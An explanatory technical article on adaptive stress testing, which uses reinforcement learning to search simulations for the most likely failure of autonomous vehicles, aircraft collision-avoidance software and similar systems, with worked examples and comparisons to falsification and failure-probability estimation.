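# Adaptive stress testing: searching simulations for the most likely failure of an autonomous system

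## Why rare failures are hard to find in simulation

Adaptive stress testing is a method for finding the most likely way an autonomous system can fail. Engineers use it in computer simulations of systems such as self-driving vehicles and the software that warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision. A learning algorithm sets the conditions the system cannot control, such as sensor errors, gusts of wind or the movements of people nearby, and searches for a plausible combination that leads to failure. The simpler method, running the system many times under random conditions and counting the failures, works poorly on a system that rarely fails.

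### Simulators, disturbances and paths

Here, a simulator combines the system under test with its environment. The system is the controller, vehicle or piece of software that engineers are testing for failures, and the environment includes the road or airspace, the physics, and everyone else on the scene. The two run in a loop. At each time step the environment passes an observation to the system, the system responds with an action (brake, steer, climb), and the environment moves to its next state. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) explains that testers need both parts because a requirement such as "do not hit a pedestrian" concerns the car and the pedestrian together, so nobody can check it by examining the car alone.

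A disturbance is anything uncertain in a simulation that a tester can set, and a disturbance model is a probability distribution that assigns each one a likelihood. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in a highway scene where another vehicle cuts in front of it. The disturbance was the error in the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position, with a new error at each time step. Their disturbance model was a bell curve centred on zero that widens with distance. For errors along the road, the standard deviation is one metre plus two centimetres for every metre of distance, so it is two metres for a vehicle fifty metres ahead. At that distance, a six-metre error has about one ninetieth of the likelihood of no error.

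Disturbance models usually come from expert judgement or recorded data. Because real sensor noise is expensive to measure and varies between hardware set-ups, Warner and colleagues instead modelled the noise that a safety requirement would permit. They argued that any sensor meeting the requirement should perform at least as well. This shortcut is sensible, but the estimated likelihood of a failure then applies to a sensor that only just meets the requirement.

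The simulator itself may also be wrong. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a company that makes self-driving technology, doubted that anyone could validate a traffic simulator well enough to rely on it. A simulator that predicts one driving program's accident rate perfectly can still miss accidents caused by a new version. The new version might, once in a hundred million times, do something odd that confuses human drivers. If the simulated drivers do not get confused, the accident will not happen in the simulation, and no search inside the simulator can find it.

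A path is the sequence of disturbances and resulting states in one simulation run. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) assume in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that the disturbances at different steps are independent. The likelihood of a path is then the product of the likelihoods of its disturbances.

The number of possible paths through a simulation grows exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose a pedestrian can speed up, keep pace or slow down at each step. Every extra step triples the number of paths, so two steps give nine, ten give 59,049, and twenty-four give about 282 billion. Real disturbances are much more varied. In an intersection simulation from *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025), the car under test reads a noisy sensor 23 times per run, and each reading has four errors, two in position and two in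 velocity. One path therefore involves 92 separate numbers. Even if each could only be "too high" or "too low", there would be about 5 × 10²⁷ paths, far too many to check one by one.

### How many random runs it takes

Direct Monte Carlo simulation does not require listing every possible path. The tester draws every disturbance at random from the disturbance model, runs the simulation to the end, records whether the system failed, and repeats the process. The share of runs that fail is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability, and a large number of possible paths does not make the estimate less accurate. But when failures are rare, almost every run ends without one.

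The truck can show how rarity arises. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a collision needs the sensor to place the other vehicle at least two standard deviations too far ahead at four steps in a row. One such error turns up about once in 44 steps, which is nothing remarkable. Four in succession have a probability of (1/44)⁴, or about one in 3.7 million. A run of 50 steps offers 47 places for the streak to begin, so roughly one run in 80,000 would contain it. (Real sensor errors often persist from one moment to the next, which would make the streak far more common. A disturbance model with independent errors can badly understate that kind of failure.)

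If a run fails with probability p, then N random runs contain no failure with probability (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. At N = 1/p, the tester expects one failure on average but still has about a 37% chance of seeing none. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3/p runs. *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (2026) also describes the number of runs needed as proportional to 1/p. It adds that the error of the estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so halving the error takes four times as many runs.

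Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used this reasoning to argue against testing self-driving cars by miles driven on real roads. They put the chance of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving. Showing that a self-driving car matches this would take more than a million hours, or 30 million miles at 30 miles per hour. They thought society would demand a car a thousand times safer, which would take 30 billion miles. Any change to the planning software would mean driving those miles again.

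Simulation makes it easier to test a vehicle over many miles, but it can still take too much computing time. Wang and colleagues simulated one car crossing a four-way intersection as a second car approached, and their random runs occupied a dedicated computer cluster for three weeks.

| Road the second car comes from | Random runs | Collisions | Runs per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite the tested car | 2,500,000 | 1,892 | about 1,300 |
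| East | 11,000,000 | 1,017 | about 10,800 |
| West | 50,000,000 | 1,083 | about 46,200 |
| Same road as the tested car | 707,200,000 | 1,028 | about 688,000 |

The starting road alone changes the collision rate by a factor of about 500, so a tester who had tried only the first row could not have known how many simulations the last row would need to produce a collision. These rates are also rather high, because Wang and colleagues chose a sensor noise level that would produce a reasonable number of failures. Their simulator needed little enough computation to run hundreds of millions of times.

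Each run of the truck's simulator took about 47 seconds, and 2,000 random runs took 26 hours. A simple driver formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, crashed in 40.1% of its random runs. The commercial planner never crashed, so Warner and colleagues had no failures to study. By the arithmetic above, zero failures in 2,000 runs gives 95% confidence only that the failure probability is below about one in 670. If the truck's collisions were as rare as those in the last row of the table, a tester would wait a little over a year, on average, for the first one. Liu and Feng (2024) named this problem the "curse of rarity" in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*.

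Adaptive stress testing did much better on the same truck. After 1,000 training runs, which took about nine hours, it produced a collision in 94.6% of a further 300 runs. Because the algorithm chose the noise, this percentage measures how quickly a tester can find failures to study, not the truck's crash rate.

When random runs find no failure, the tester can state a bound on the failure rate, like the one-in-670 figure. When a guided search finds none, no such simple formula applies, because the search did not sample paths in proportion to their likelihood. In an overview of these methods, the Stanford AI Lab listed as an open question how sure one can be of a system's safety after finding no failure.

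### Failures that no system can rule out

Formal verification can show that some systems never fail, either by mathematical proof or by exhaustive checking of a model, but Corso and colleagues note that it often has difficulty with large systems. For a car on the road, the claim that it never fails is usually false, because other drivers can cause crashes it cannot avoid. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show a car surrounded by others in dense traffic, unable to stop one of them from driving into it. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) describes a similar case, in which a car is in the middle of a queue at a traffic signal and a distracted truck driver approaches from behind.

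Some of the remaining risk in aviation is a small risk that designers accept to keep alerts at a tolerable rate. Software that warned pilots at the slightest sign of trouble would prevent more near misses, but it would also give them many needless alerts.

A search algorithm whose only task is to cause a collision can settle on the swerving car, because that collision is easy to arrange, but the engineer learns nothing from it. Lee and colleagues therefore search for the most likely failure, using the disturbance model to rank failures by probability. The swerve requires several very improbable movements by the other driver, so it scores far lower than a collision that needs only a moderate sensor error at a bad moment. An engineer may also be able to prevent the second kind of collision.

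The system may be unable to prevent even a likely failure. Using a second search method, Warner and colleagues collected nine truck collisions and calculated the braking needed to avoid each one. In four of them it exceeded 7 metres per second squared, more than the truck's brakes can deliver, so they classed those four as unavoidable and the other five as planner failures. The required braking passed that limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average, so "unavoidable" applies only to the moment just before the collision. A truck that had left a longer gap might have avoided some of the four.

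Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would sort accidents by blame instead of likelihood. They write rules for reasonable care as mathematics and try to prove that the car never causes an accident, whatever others do. This requires agreement on what reasonable driving is, and they expected regulators to help set the numbers in those rules. Sorting by likelihood doesn't require that agreement, but its results depend heavily on the disturbance model.

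### Decision processes and reinforcement learning

A failure usually builds up over many steps, so a tester who picks disturbances makes a series of choices, each of which affects what can happen later. The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward, a number the decision-maker receives at each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

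For example, a delivery robot in a lobby has to reach an office upstairs. The ramp always takes three minutes. The lift takes one minute and stops at the right floor 80% of the time. Otherwise it leaves the robot on the wrong floor, and getting from there to the office takes another five minutes. The states are the lobby, the wrong floor and the office. In the lobby, the robot has two actions, ramp and lift. The reward for each move is minus the number of minutes it takes.

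A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and "always take the lift" is one. The return is the sum of the rewards along a path: −3 by the ramp, −1 for a good lift ride, −6 for a bad one. Because chance plays a part, the sensible way to compare policies is by their average return. The lift's is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−6) = −2, so it beats the ramp. (Many textbook versions shrink later rewards by a discount factor. Lee and colleagues leave rewards at full value, since every run ends after a limited number of steps.)

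That calculation took one line of arithmetic because the probabilities were known. Reinforcement learning is for problems where the probabilities are unknown or there are too many states to work through. The learner, called an agent, tries actions, records the rewards and shifts towards the actions that have led to high returns. It can learn without equations for the process as long as it can run the process repeatedly, which a simulator allows.

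Bad luck early on can mislead the robot. One time in five, its first lift ride goes wrong, and its record for the lift is then −6, against −3 for the ramp. If it always chose the option with the better record, it would keep taking the ramp and never discover its mistake. Learning algorithms therefore sometimes try actions that look worse, and deciding how often to do this is a large part of their design.

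In adaptive stress testing, the agent acts as the tester. Its actions are the disturbances, the system under test is part of the environment it acts on, and its reward favours paths that reach a failure through likely disturbances. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced the method in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, presented at an avionics conference in September 2015, to test a prototype of the software that keeps aircraft from colliding.

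## How the search for a failure becomes a decision problem

A reinforcement learning agent maximises whatever reward it receives, so a tester has to turn "the most likely failure" into a formula before the search starts. The formula has hardly changed over the years. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) looks for collisions between simulated ships, and it starts from the same objective and three-part reward that Lee and colleagues used for aircraft.

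### The objective, and an example with nine steps

The path must end in a failure event, which the user defines as a set of states, such as every state in which a car touches a pedestrian. Among the paths that meet this condition, the solver (the algorithm that chooses the disturbances) looks for the one with the largest path likelihood:

p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ₋₁ | sₙ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the disturbance at step t, sₜ is the simulation state at that step, and p(xₜ | sₜ) is the likelihood of that disturbance in that state under the disturbance model. A path that ends without a failure is not a solution, however likely it is.

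One can work out the answer by hand in a small case. Suppose a drone is meant to hover during a run of nine steps. At each step the wind pushes it sideways by a random amount drawn from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The pushes are independent, and the drone fails if they add up to at least 9 after the ninth step.

The density of a single push x is proportional to e^(−x²/2). Multiplying the densities of all nine pushes gives a path likelihood proportional to e^(−S/2), where S is the sum of the squared pushes, so the most likely failure is the failing path with the smallest S. For a given total push, S is smallest when all nine pushes are equal, because any unevenness increases the sum of the squares. The most likely failure is therefore a push of 1 at every step, with S = 9. Each of these pushes is ordinary, since about one step in six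 brings a push of 1 or more. One push of 9 and eight calm steps would also bring the drone down, but then S = 81, and the path is less likely by a factor of e³⁶, or about 4 × 10¹⁵.

### Turning the product into a sum

Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, but the objective here is a product of probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, because log(ab) = log a + log b. If the agent receives log p(xₜ | sₜ) at each step, its rewards add up to the logarithm of the path likelihood.

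The path with the largest sum also has the largest product, because the logarithm is an increasing function. Lee and colleagues mistakenly attribute this step to the "convexity" of the logarithm. The logarithm is concave, and convexity would not guarantee that the paths stay in the same order anyway. For example, 1/x is convex for positive x but would reverse their order.

Logarithms also keep the numbers within the range a computer can represent. A run of 100 steps with ten standard normal disturbances per step has a density of at most 10⁻³⁹⁹, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. The natural logarithm of that maximum is about −919.

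Log p is lower for less likely disturbances, so the reward must *add* it. Several papers get this sign wrong. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, give the agent −log P at each step, which would reward it for choosing the least likely disturbances. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, subtract a term that they recommend making proportional to log P, with the same effect. Corso and colleagues write log p as a quantity to minimise. The intention is clear from the surrounding text in each paper, and Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, print the signs correctly. Anyone coding the method from a formula can check the sign by making one disturbance more extreme and seeing whether the reward falls.

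The largest return is sure to belong to the most likely failure only if later rewards count in full, which requires a discount factor of 1. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2018) trained a neural-network solver with a discount factor of 0.99 in their first experiments with a car at a crosswalk. Over 100 steps, the penalty for a disturbance at the last step is then only 37% of the penalty for the same disturbance at the first, so the return understates how unlikely late disturbances are.

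The other condition arises because reinforcement learning maximises an average return, while the objective concerns one path. If the disturbances completely determine what happens next in the simulator, the best sequence of disturbances is also the best policy, so maximising the average also finds the best path. But a solver picks some disturbances at random while it explores, so its final policy may not reproduce the best path it found. Lee and colleagues therefore store the highest-scoring path of the whole search and return it.

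### The reward

The complete reward depends on whether the run is over and how it ended:

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The run has ended in a failure event | R_E, a fixed number, zero or more |
| The run has ended without a failure | −d, where d is the miss distance |
| The run is still going | log p(x given s) |

The miss distance d measures how close a run came to failure. Without it, the solver would have little to guide it early on, when nearly every run ends harmlessly. Koren and Kochenderfer point out that a mature system fails only after a series of unlikely disturbances, so rewarding log-likelihood alone may draw the solver away from failures. The miss distance lets the solver tell a near miss from an uneventful run and build on the near miss. Where no sensible measure exists, Lee and colleagues suggest a large negative constant in place of −d.

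The user has to define the miss distance, and it is easy to choose a misleading one. Lee and colleagues used the straight-line distance between two aircraft at their closest point. Their failure event was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The miss distance does not always reflect how close a pair is to this event. Two aircraft at the same altitude and 510 feet apart are 10 feet from a failure, while two aircraft with one 150 feet directly above the other are 50 feet from one. But the miss distances are 510 feet and 150 feet, so the solver treats the second pair as much closer to failing.

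In the crosswalk experiments, Koren and colleagues measured the distance between car and pedestrian at the end of the run instead of at their closest point. If a car narrowly misses a pedestrian and drives on for two seconds at 11 metres per second, it finishes about 22 metres away, so that run scores worse than one in which the car stops five metres short.

A third example comes from NASA's *fmdtools-AdaStress integration*, a tutorial that stress-tests a simulated pump. The failure event is a pressure above 15 at ten time steps, and the miss distance is the number of time steps at which the pressure was 15 or less. A pressure of 14.9 therefore counts the same as 3, and the solver can't reduce the miss distance by raising the pressure unless it exceeds 15.

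### When a harmless run outscores a failure

The reward combines log-likelihoods with miss distances, which are different kinds of quantity, so a harmless path can have a higher return than a failure. For example, a failing path whose log-likelihoods add up to −40, with R_E = 0, has a return of −40. A harmless path of likely disturbances with a total log-likelihood of −2 and a final miss distance of 20 has a return of −2 − 20 = −22. A solver that maximised the return perfectly would therefore choose the harmless path over the failure.

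The choice of units alone can determine which path scores higher. If the 20 is in metres and the user switches to centimetres, the harmless path scores −2,002, which is lower than the failure's score.

The same problem arises if the drone is a little sturdier. Suppose it fails only when the pushes add up to at least 18, and the miss distance is the amount by which the sum falls short. The most likely failure is then a push of 2 at every step, which has a reward of −18 (leaving out a constant that is the same for all nine-step paths). A push of 1 at every step has a reward of −13.5, made up of −4.5 for likelihood and −9 for the miss distance. The highest reward therefore goes to a path on which the drone survives, even though the drone can fail and its most likely failure is well defined.

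This problem is hard to see in the last line of the derivation by Lee and colleagues, where they replace the sum of logs with the product of likelihoods but leave the event reward and miss distance unchanged. With the numbers above, the failing path would then score e⁻⁴⁰, which is practically zero, and the harmless one e⁻² − 20, or about −19.9, so the failure would rank first. But the solver receives the sum of logs, which ranks the failure second. Lee and colleagues do state, in the text around the derivation, that the gap between R_E and −d must be large enough to prevent this.

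The usual remedy is a large fixed penalty for every run that ends without a failure. Koren and colleagues write the final reward of a harmless run as −α − βf, where α is the fixed penalty, f is a measure such as the distance between car and pedestrian, and β sets its weight. Raising R_E by the same amount has the same effect, since only the difference in reward between failing and harmless runs matters. In the first example, any α above 18 gives the failure the higher total reward. For the sturdier drone, the threshold is 4.5.

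In their 2021 paper, Koren and colleagues write the penalty as infinite in theory, but a learning algorithm can't learn from an average that includes minus infinity, so the working versions use large finite numbers. In 2018 Koren and colleagues used a penalty of 10,000 plus 1,000 for every metre between car and pedestrian. A later version, in AST Toolbox's *Source code for ast_toolbox.rewards.example_av_reward*, multiplies both by ten. At that rate, one metre outweighs anything the likelihood terms normally add up to, so the search first closes the distance and starts to improve the likelihood only once it has a collision.

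A heavier weight on the miss distance can sometimes replace the fixed penalty. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, multiplied a miss distance by 100 to bring it into the expected range of the log-likelihood. Doubling the weight is enough for the sturdier drone, because each extra push brings it a little nearer to failure. If a small change in the disturbances makes the miss distance jump, only the fixed penalty is reliable.

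Corso and colleagues describe a score, to be minimized, that needs no such constant. A harmless path's score is the value of a safety measure, and a failing path's score is minus its likelihood. As long as the safety measure is never negative, every failure scores lower than every harmless path, and likelier failures score lower than unlikely ones. The drawback is that the score applies to whole paths, so a step-by-step learner gets no feedback until the run is over.

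The default settings don't fix this problem. Moss and colleagues say that R_E is generally zero, and zero is also the default in their software, according to POMDPStressTesting.jl's *Library/Interface*. When a search returns a harmless path, the solver may still have found a failure and ranked it lower. Keeping a separate record of every failure is therefore worthwhile, and the same package can print the number of failures and the highest log-likelihood among them.

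### Densities above one

Sitorus and colleagues explain the likelihood term by saying that likely disturbances have probabilities near one, so their logarithms are near zero. That is true when a disturbance has a few possible values and one of them is nearly certain. But wind, acceleration and sensor error are continuous, so p is a probability density, meaning probability per unit of the disturbance, and it can be larger than one. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01 has a peak density of about 39.9, whose logarithm is about 3.7, so each calm step adds about 3.7 to the reward.

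This does no harm when all runs have the same length, since every path gets the same bonus. But a collision ends a run early. If a car can hit a pedestrian at step 20, or in the same way at step 30 after ten extra calm steps, the later collision scores 37 points more. Harmless runs, which last until the time limit, also get the bonus, so the fixed penalty has to be even larger.

The effect depends on the choice of units. If the disturbance with standard deviation 0.01 is a position error in metres, the same error in centimetres has a standard deviation of 1 and a peak density of 0.4, whose logarithm is −0.9. Each calm step now lowers the score, so the earlier collision's total is 9 points higher, with no change to the car or the pedestrian.

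The peak log density is positive in some real set-ups. The reward code in the AST Toolbox models the pedestrian's behaviour and the sensor errors as six independent normal disturbances, five with a variance of 0.1 and one with a variance of 0.01. Their joint peak density is about 12.7, so if the reward used the true log density, each calm step would add about 2.5, or 127 over 50 steps.

One solution is to subtract the logarithm of the peak density from the log density at each step. For a normal disturbance, the result is −z²/2, where z is the disturbance's distance from its mean in standard deviations. A step with the disturbance at its mean then scores zero in any units, and every other step scores less than zero. This is a convention, and it can change the ranking of failures. In the truck experiments of Warner and colleagues, the standard deviation of the sensor error grew with distance,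 so the peak density was lower when the other vehicle was far away. The scores with and without the subtraction can therefore rank even paths of the same length differently.

### Substitutes for the likelihood

The crosswalk experiments scored each step by its Mahalanobis distance instead of its log-likelihood. This distance measures how far a set of numbers lies from its mean, accounting for the spread of each number and the correlations between them. For a single number, it is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. For several independent numbers, it is the square root of the sum of their squared distances, so two disturbances of 3 and 4 standard deviations in the same step have a Mahalanobis distance of 5.

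Koren and colleagues gave the solver −log(1 + M) at each step, where M is this distance, and described M as a proxy for the probability of the action. Koren and Kochenderfer used −M, as does the toolbox code. For normal disturbances, the log-likelihood without its constant is −M²/2. All three scores fall as a disturbance becomes more extreme, so they rank disturbances at a single step in the same order. But they can rank whole paths very differently, because a path's score is a sum over steps.

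The original drone, which fails at a sum of 9, shows how. These are the totals for three ways of bringing it down:

| Pushes | −M²/2 (log-likelihood) | −M | −log(1 + M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at each of nine steps | −4.5 | −9 | −6.2 |
| 3 at each of three steps | −13.5 | −9 | −4.2 |
| 9 at one step | −40.5 | −9 | −2.3 |

Under the log-likelihood, the steady wind scores by far the best. Under −M, all three paths tie with every other path on which the wind never blows backwards and the pushes add up to exactly 9, so which one the solver returns depends on arbitrary details of the search. Under −log(1 + M), the order reverses and the solver looks for a single enormous gust, even though a push of 9 or more has a probability of about one in 10¹⁹ at any given step.

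A tester who specifies normal disturbances but uses either of these scores is no longer searching for the most likely failure under the specified model. A score of −M would be exactly right for a single disturbance whose density falls off as e^(−M), which makes large disturbances much more likely than a normal distribution does. No disturbance model corresponds to −log(1 + M), because its density would have to be proportional to 1/(1 + M), and the area under that curve is infinite.

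The substitutes did not save computation. The toolbox code computes M² and then takes the square root, when −M²/2 would have given the log-likelihood up to an additive constant. The substitutes avoid the positive scores that true densities can produce, but −M²/2 avoids them too.

These differences matter most for failures that build up over time. A brief, violent disturbance and a small, persistent one need different fixes, perhaps outlier rejection for the first and correction of a steady bias for the second. An engineer who assumes the solver's answer is the most likely threat could work on the wrong one.

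### What the simulator must provide

The method asks little of the simulator. Lee and colleagues need three functions:

- *Initialize* puts the simulation back into the same starting state.
- *Step* applies one disturbance, advances the simulation by one time step, and returns the likelihood of the disturbance, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance.
- *IsTerminal* reports whether the run is over, because of a failure or because it has reached its time limit.

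The software package POMDPStressTesting.jl has separate functions for the miss distance and the failure test. In AdaStress, a package released under NASA's open-source licence, the miss distance is desirable but optional, while the random variables must follow a modelled probability distribution. The pump tutorial connects its simulator to AdaStress with five one-line functions.

The system under test can be a black box, which matters when it is a supplier's compiled software. Moss and colleagues note that a tester can often work out the failure test and the miss distance from the system's output alone. The environment has to be more open because it supplies the likelihood of each disturbance. Some solvers set the disturbances directly. Others choose only the seed for the simulator's random number generator, and the simulator then draws the disturbances and returns their likelihood.

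All the randomness in a run has to come from the disturbances or the seeds. If the simulator adds other noise, the same disturbances can cause a crash on one run and not on the next, and the path likelihood doesn't account for that noise. When the simulator is fully repeatable, engineers can replay any failure. The solver can also return to any earlier point by restarting and repeating the disturbances that led there, so the simulator doesn't need to save and reload its state.

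The solver can work without seeing the simulator's state. In the crosswalk experiments, Koren and colleagues gave their neural network the pedestrians' positions and velocities relative to the car, while their tree search identified each situation only by the choices that had led to it. Sitorus and colleagues used a neural network with a memory of earlier observations because their ship simulator joins separately built models whose inner workings may be hidden.

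Calls to *Step* take up almost all the computing time, so Koren and colleagues compared their solvers by the number of calls each one needed. This number does not depend on the computer or the programming language.

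## The most likely failure, the worst failure and the probability of failure

Engineers also use simulators like these for falsification and failure probability estimation, which Corso and colleagues treat as separate tasks from the search for the most likely failure. Falsification searches for any input that makes a system violate a stated requirement, and sometimes for the input that causes the most severe violation. Failure probability estimation measures how often the system fails, counting every way it can fail. The hovering drone shows how different the answers can be for the three tasks.

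The drone fails if its nine standard normal pushes add up to at least 9. A worst case exists only if the pushes have a limit, so suppose no push can exceed 3.

| Question | Answer for the drone |
|---|---|
| What is the worst failure? | A push of 3 at every step, for a total of 27 |
| What is the most likely failure? | A push of 1 at every step, for a total of 9 |
| How probable is a failure? | 0.00135, or about one run in 740 |

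The probability of failure comes from the sum of the pushes, which is normal with a standard deviation of 3, so a total of 9 is three standard deviations above the mean. This calculation ignores the limit, which would lower the probability slightly. The squared pushes add up to 81 in the worst failure and 9 in the most likely one, so the worst failure is e³⁶, or about 4 × 10¹⁵, times less likely.

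### Scoring a requirement

Testers usually write the requirement for falsification in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about signals over time, such as "the speed stays below 120 for 30 seconds". Robustness is a signed number that measures how far a run is from violating such a statement. Ernst, Zhang and Sedwards (2018), in *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input*, build it up from simple rules:

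- A basic condition such as "the speed v is below 120" scores its margin at that moment, 120 − v.
- "Not A" scores minus the robustness of A.
- "A and B" scores the lower of the two values, and "A or B" the higher.
- "Always A" scores the lowest value of A over the time window, and "eventually A" the highest.

A run with a top speed of 110 therefore has a robustness of 10, and a run with a top speed of 125 has a robustness of −5. A run meets the requirement if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative.

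Robustness resembles the miss distance. For the requirement "the car never touches the pedestrian", robustness is the smallest gap between them during the run. But adaptive stress testing stops using the miss distance once a failure occurs, whereas robustness can keep falling below zero as a violation gets worse.

Because the rules keep only the lowest or highest value, robustness sometimes can't guide a search. Ernst and colleagues tested a simulated automatic gearbox against the requirement that the speed exceed 40 whenever the car is in fourth gear. The robustness is infinite until a run reaches fourth gear, so it gives the search no information about how to get there.

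### Searching for low robustness

S-TaLiRo and Breach, two established falsification tools, treat the search as numerical optimisation. They describe the input by a few numbers, such as the throttle and brake settings at four points in time. They run the simulation, compute the robustness, and use an optimiser to choose new numbers, repeating this until the robustness drops below zero or the search reaches its limit. Users can choose among several optimisers. Simulated annealing makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse result, which helps it escape local minima. CMA-ES samples a group of candidate inputs, then adjusts the distribution it samples from to favour inputs like the best ones.

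These optimisers adjust the whole input signal at once, after the run has ended. In *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Akazaki, Liu and colleagues (2018) instead trained an agent to choose the input step by step, based on the system's output. The reward at each step is e^(−ρ) − 1, where ρ is the robustness at that step. The reward grows steeply as the system approaches a violation, so the steps with the lowest robustness dominate the total.

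Akazaki and colleagues tried two learning algorithms on a simulated gearbox, with 20 attempts per requirement and at most 200 runs per attempt. For a plain speed limit, double deep Q-learning found a violation in every attempt, while simulated annealing and the cross-entropy method never did. But for a requirement about gear changes, the cross-entropy method succeeded in 85% of attempts and double deep Q-learning in 10%. They think double deep Q-learning did poorly partly because it tends to choose extreme inputs.

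Ernst and colleagues deliberately favoured extreme inputs. Their tree search also builds the input piece by piece, but it tries coarse choices first, such as full throttle held for a long time, and moves to finer ones as the coarse ones run out. It found a violation in all 350 attempts across seven requirements, while CMA-ES found one in 296 and random inputs in 214. On a fuel-control model it needed about four runs on average, and CMA-ES needed 121 in its successful attempts. Ernst and colleagues suspect that the method works because many benchmark requirements can be violated by a large number of inputs, many of them simple. In *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Zhang, Ernst and colleagues (2018) used a tree search to direct a hill-climbing optimiser.

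Lee and colleagues say their method differs from falsification algorithms, which they describe as looking for the failure with the lowest robustness. The algorithms do start from that formula, but both step-by-step falsifiers stop at the first violation they find, which need not be the worst failure or the most likely one. On the drone, the tree search would probably try a steady push of 3 within its first few runs and return that. The problem has hardly changed since. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses a language model to find the violating input, and it minimises the same robustness.

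### Does the most likely failure limit the risk?

In their 2020 formulation of adaptive stress testing, Koren and colleagues give two reasons to look for the most likely failure. Finding it gives engineers a failure they can fix. It also provides "a bound on the likelihood of failures", because no other failure is more likely.

The bound holds for each path separately, but not for the total probability of failure, which a regulator would want to know. Suppose the wind either gusts or stays calm at each of the nine steps, with a 10% chance of a gust, and three gusts bring the drone down. The most likely failing path has exactly three gusts and a probability of 0.1³ × 0.9⁶, or about one in 1,900. But 466 different paths end in failure, and their probabilities add up to about one in 19. Anyone who took the first number as a limit on the risk would underestimate it by a factor of about 100.

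Multiplying the probability of the most likely failing path by the number of failing paths gives a valid upper bound on the probability of failure, which is 0.25 in this example. A realistic simulation has so many paths that this bound soon exceeds one.

When disturbances are continuous, the likelihood of a path is a density, which depends on the units. The most likely failure of the original drone has a density of about 2.8 × 10⁻⁶, roughly 475 times smaller than the failure probability of 1 in 740. If the pushes are in metres, switching to centimetres divides that density by 10¹⁸, and switching to units of ten metres raises it to about 2,800. Neither change affects the failure probability.

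Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, warn that people can easily mistake such a density for evidence of very low risk. They also call it meaningless in relative terms, which goes a little too far. Changing the units multiplies the densities of all nine-step paths by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. But describing a gust by its energy instead of its speed changes the density by a factor that varies from path to path, so a different failure can rank as the most likely.

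For independent normal disturbances, the most likely failure does give an upper bound on the total failure probability. The squared pushes add up to at least 9 on every failing path, and they exceed 9 on a random path with probability 0.44. The failure probability is therefore at most 0.44, but this bound is too loose to be useful. Structural engineers get much closer with an approximation called the first-order reliability method. They take the square root of the smallest sum, here √9 = 3, and look up the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds it. For the drone, this gives the exact failure probability, 0.00135, because its failure depends on a plain sum of the pushes. The approximation gets worse if the boundary between safe and failing paths is strongly curved, or if the system can fail in several unrelated ways.

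All of this assumes that the solver has found the most likely failure. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that it can get stuck at a local optimum. More likely failures may then exist, so the likelihood of the failure it found isn't an upper bound even on the likelihood of a single failure path.

### The most likely failure is not a typical one

The drone's real failures would almost never have a push of 1 at every step. The squared pushes in a failing run add up to about 19 on average, compared with 9 for the most likely failure. About 11 of the 19 come from the steady drift that brings the drone down, and the other 8 come from ordinary variation around that drift, which contributes nothing to the failure but is present in nearly every run. In a typical failure, about one of the nine pushes goes against the drift.

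The smooth path has the highest density, but there are far more irregular paths. Fewer than one failing run in 500 has a sum below 10. The gap widens with more steps because each step adds variation.

This is partly an advantage for an engineer, because the most likely failure shows the push that causes the failure without the noise. But it would be a mistake to tune a safeguard on it alone, or to use it as a template for recognising failures in flight recordings, because a filter that detected nine identical pushes in a row would miss nearly every real failure.

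### Choosing between the three

Worst-case search needs limits on the inputs but no disturbance model, so it suits a component whose conditions of use nobody has measured. It also suits inputs that people choose freely, since a driver, for example, could plausibly hold the throttle down. But the result depends on the limits. If the drone's pushes could reach 4 instead of 3, the worst failure would be a push of 4 at every step, which is about 5 × 10¹³ times less likely than the old one. Where some disturbance can nearly always force a failure, as Lee and colleagues argue for driving, the engineer may learn little about the system from the worst case.

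A falsifier that finds no violation gives only weak reassurance. Akazaki and colleagues think an unsuccessful search suggests to some extent that the system is correct. In the fourth-gear test of Ernst and colleagues, CMA-ES found no violation in 44 of 50 attempts, although violations were so common that random inputs produced at least one in 49 of 50 attempts.

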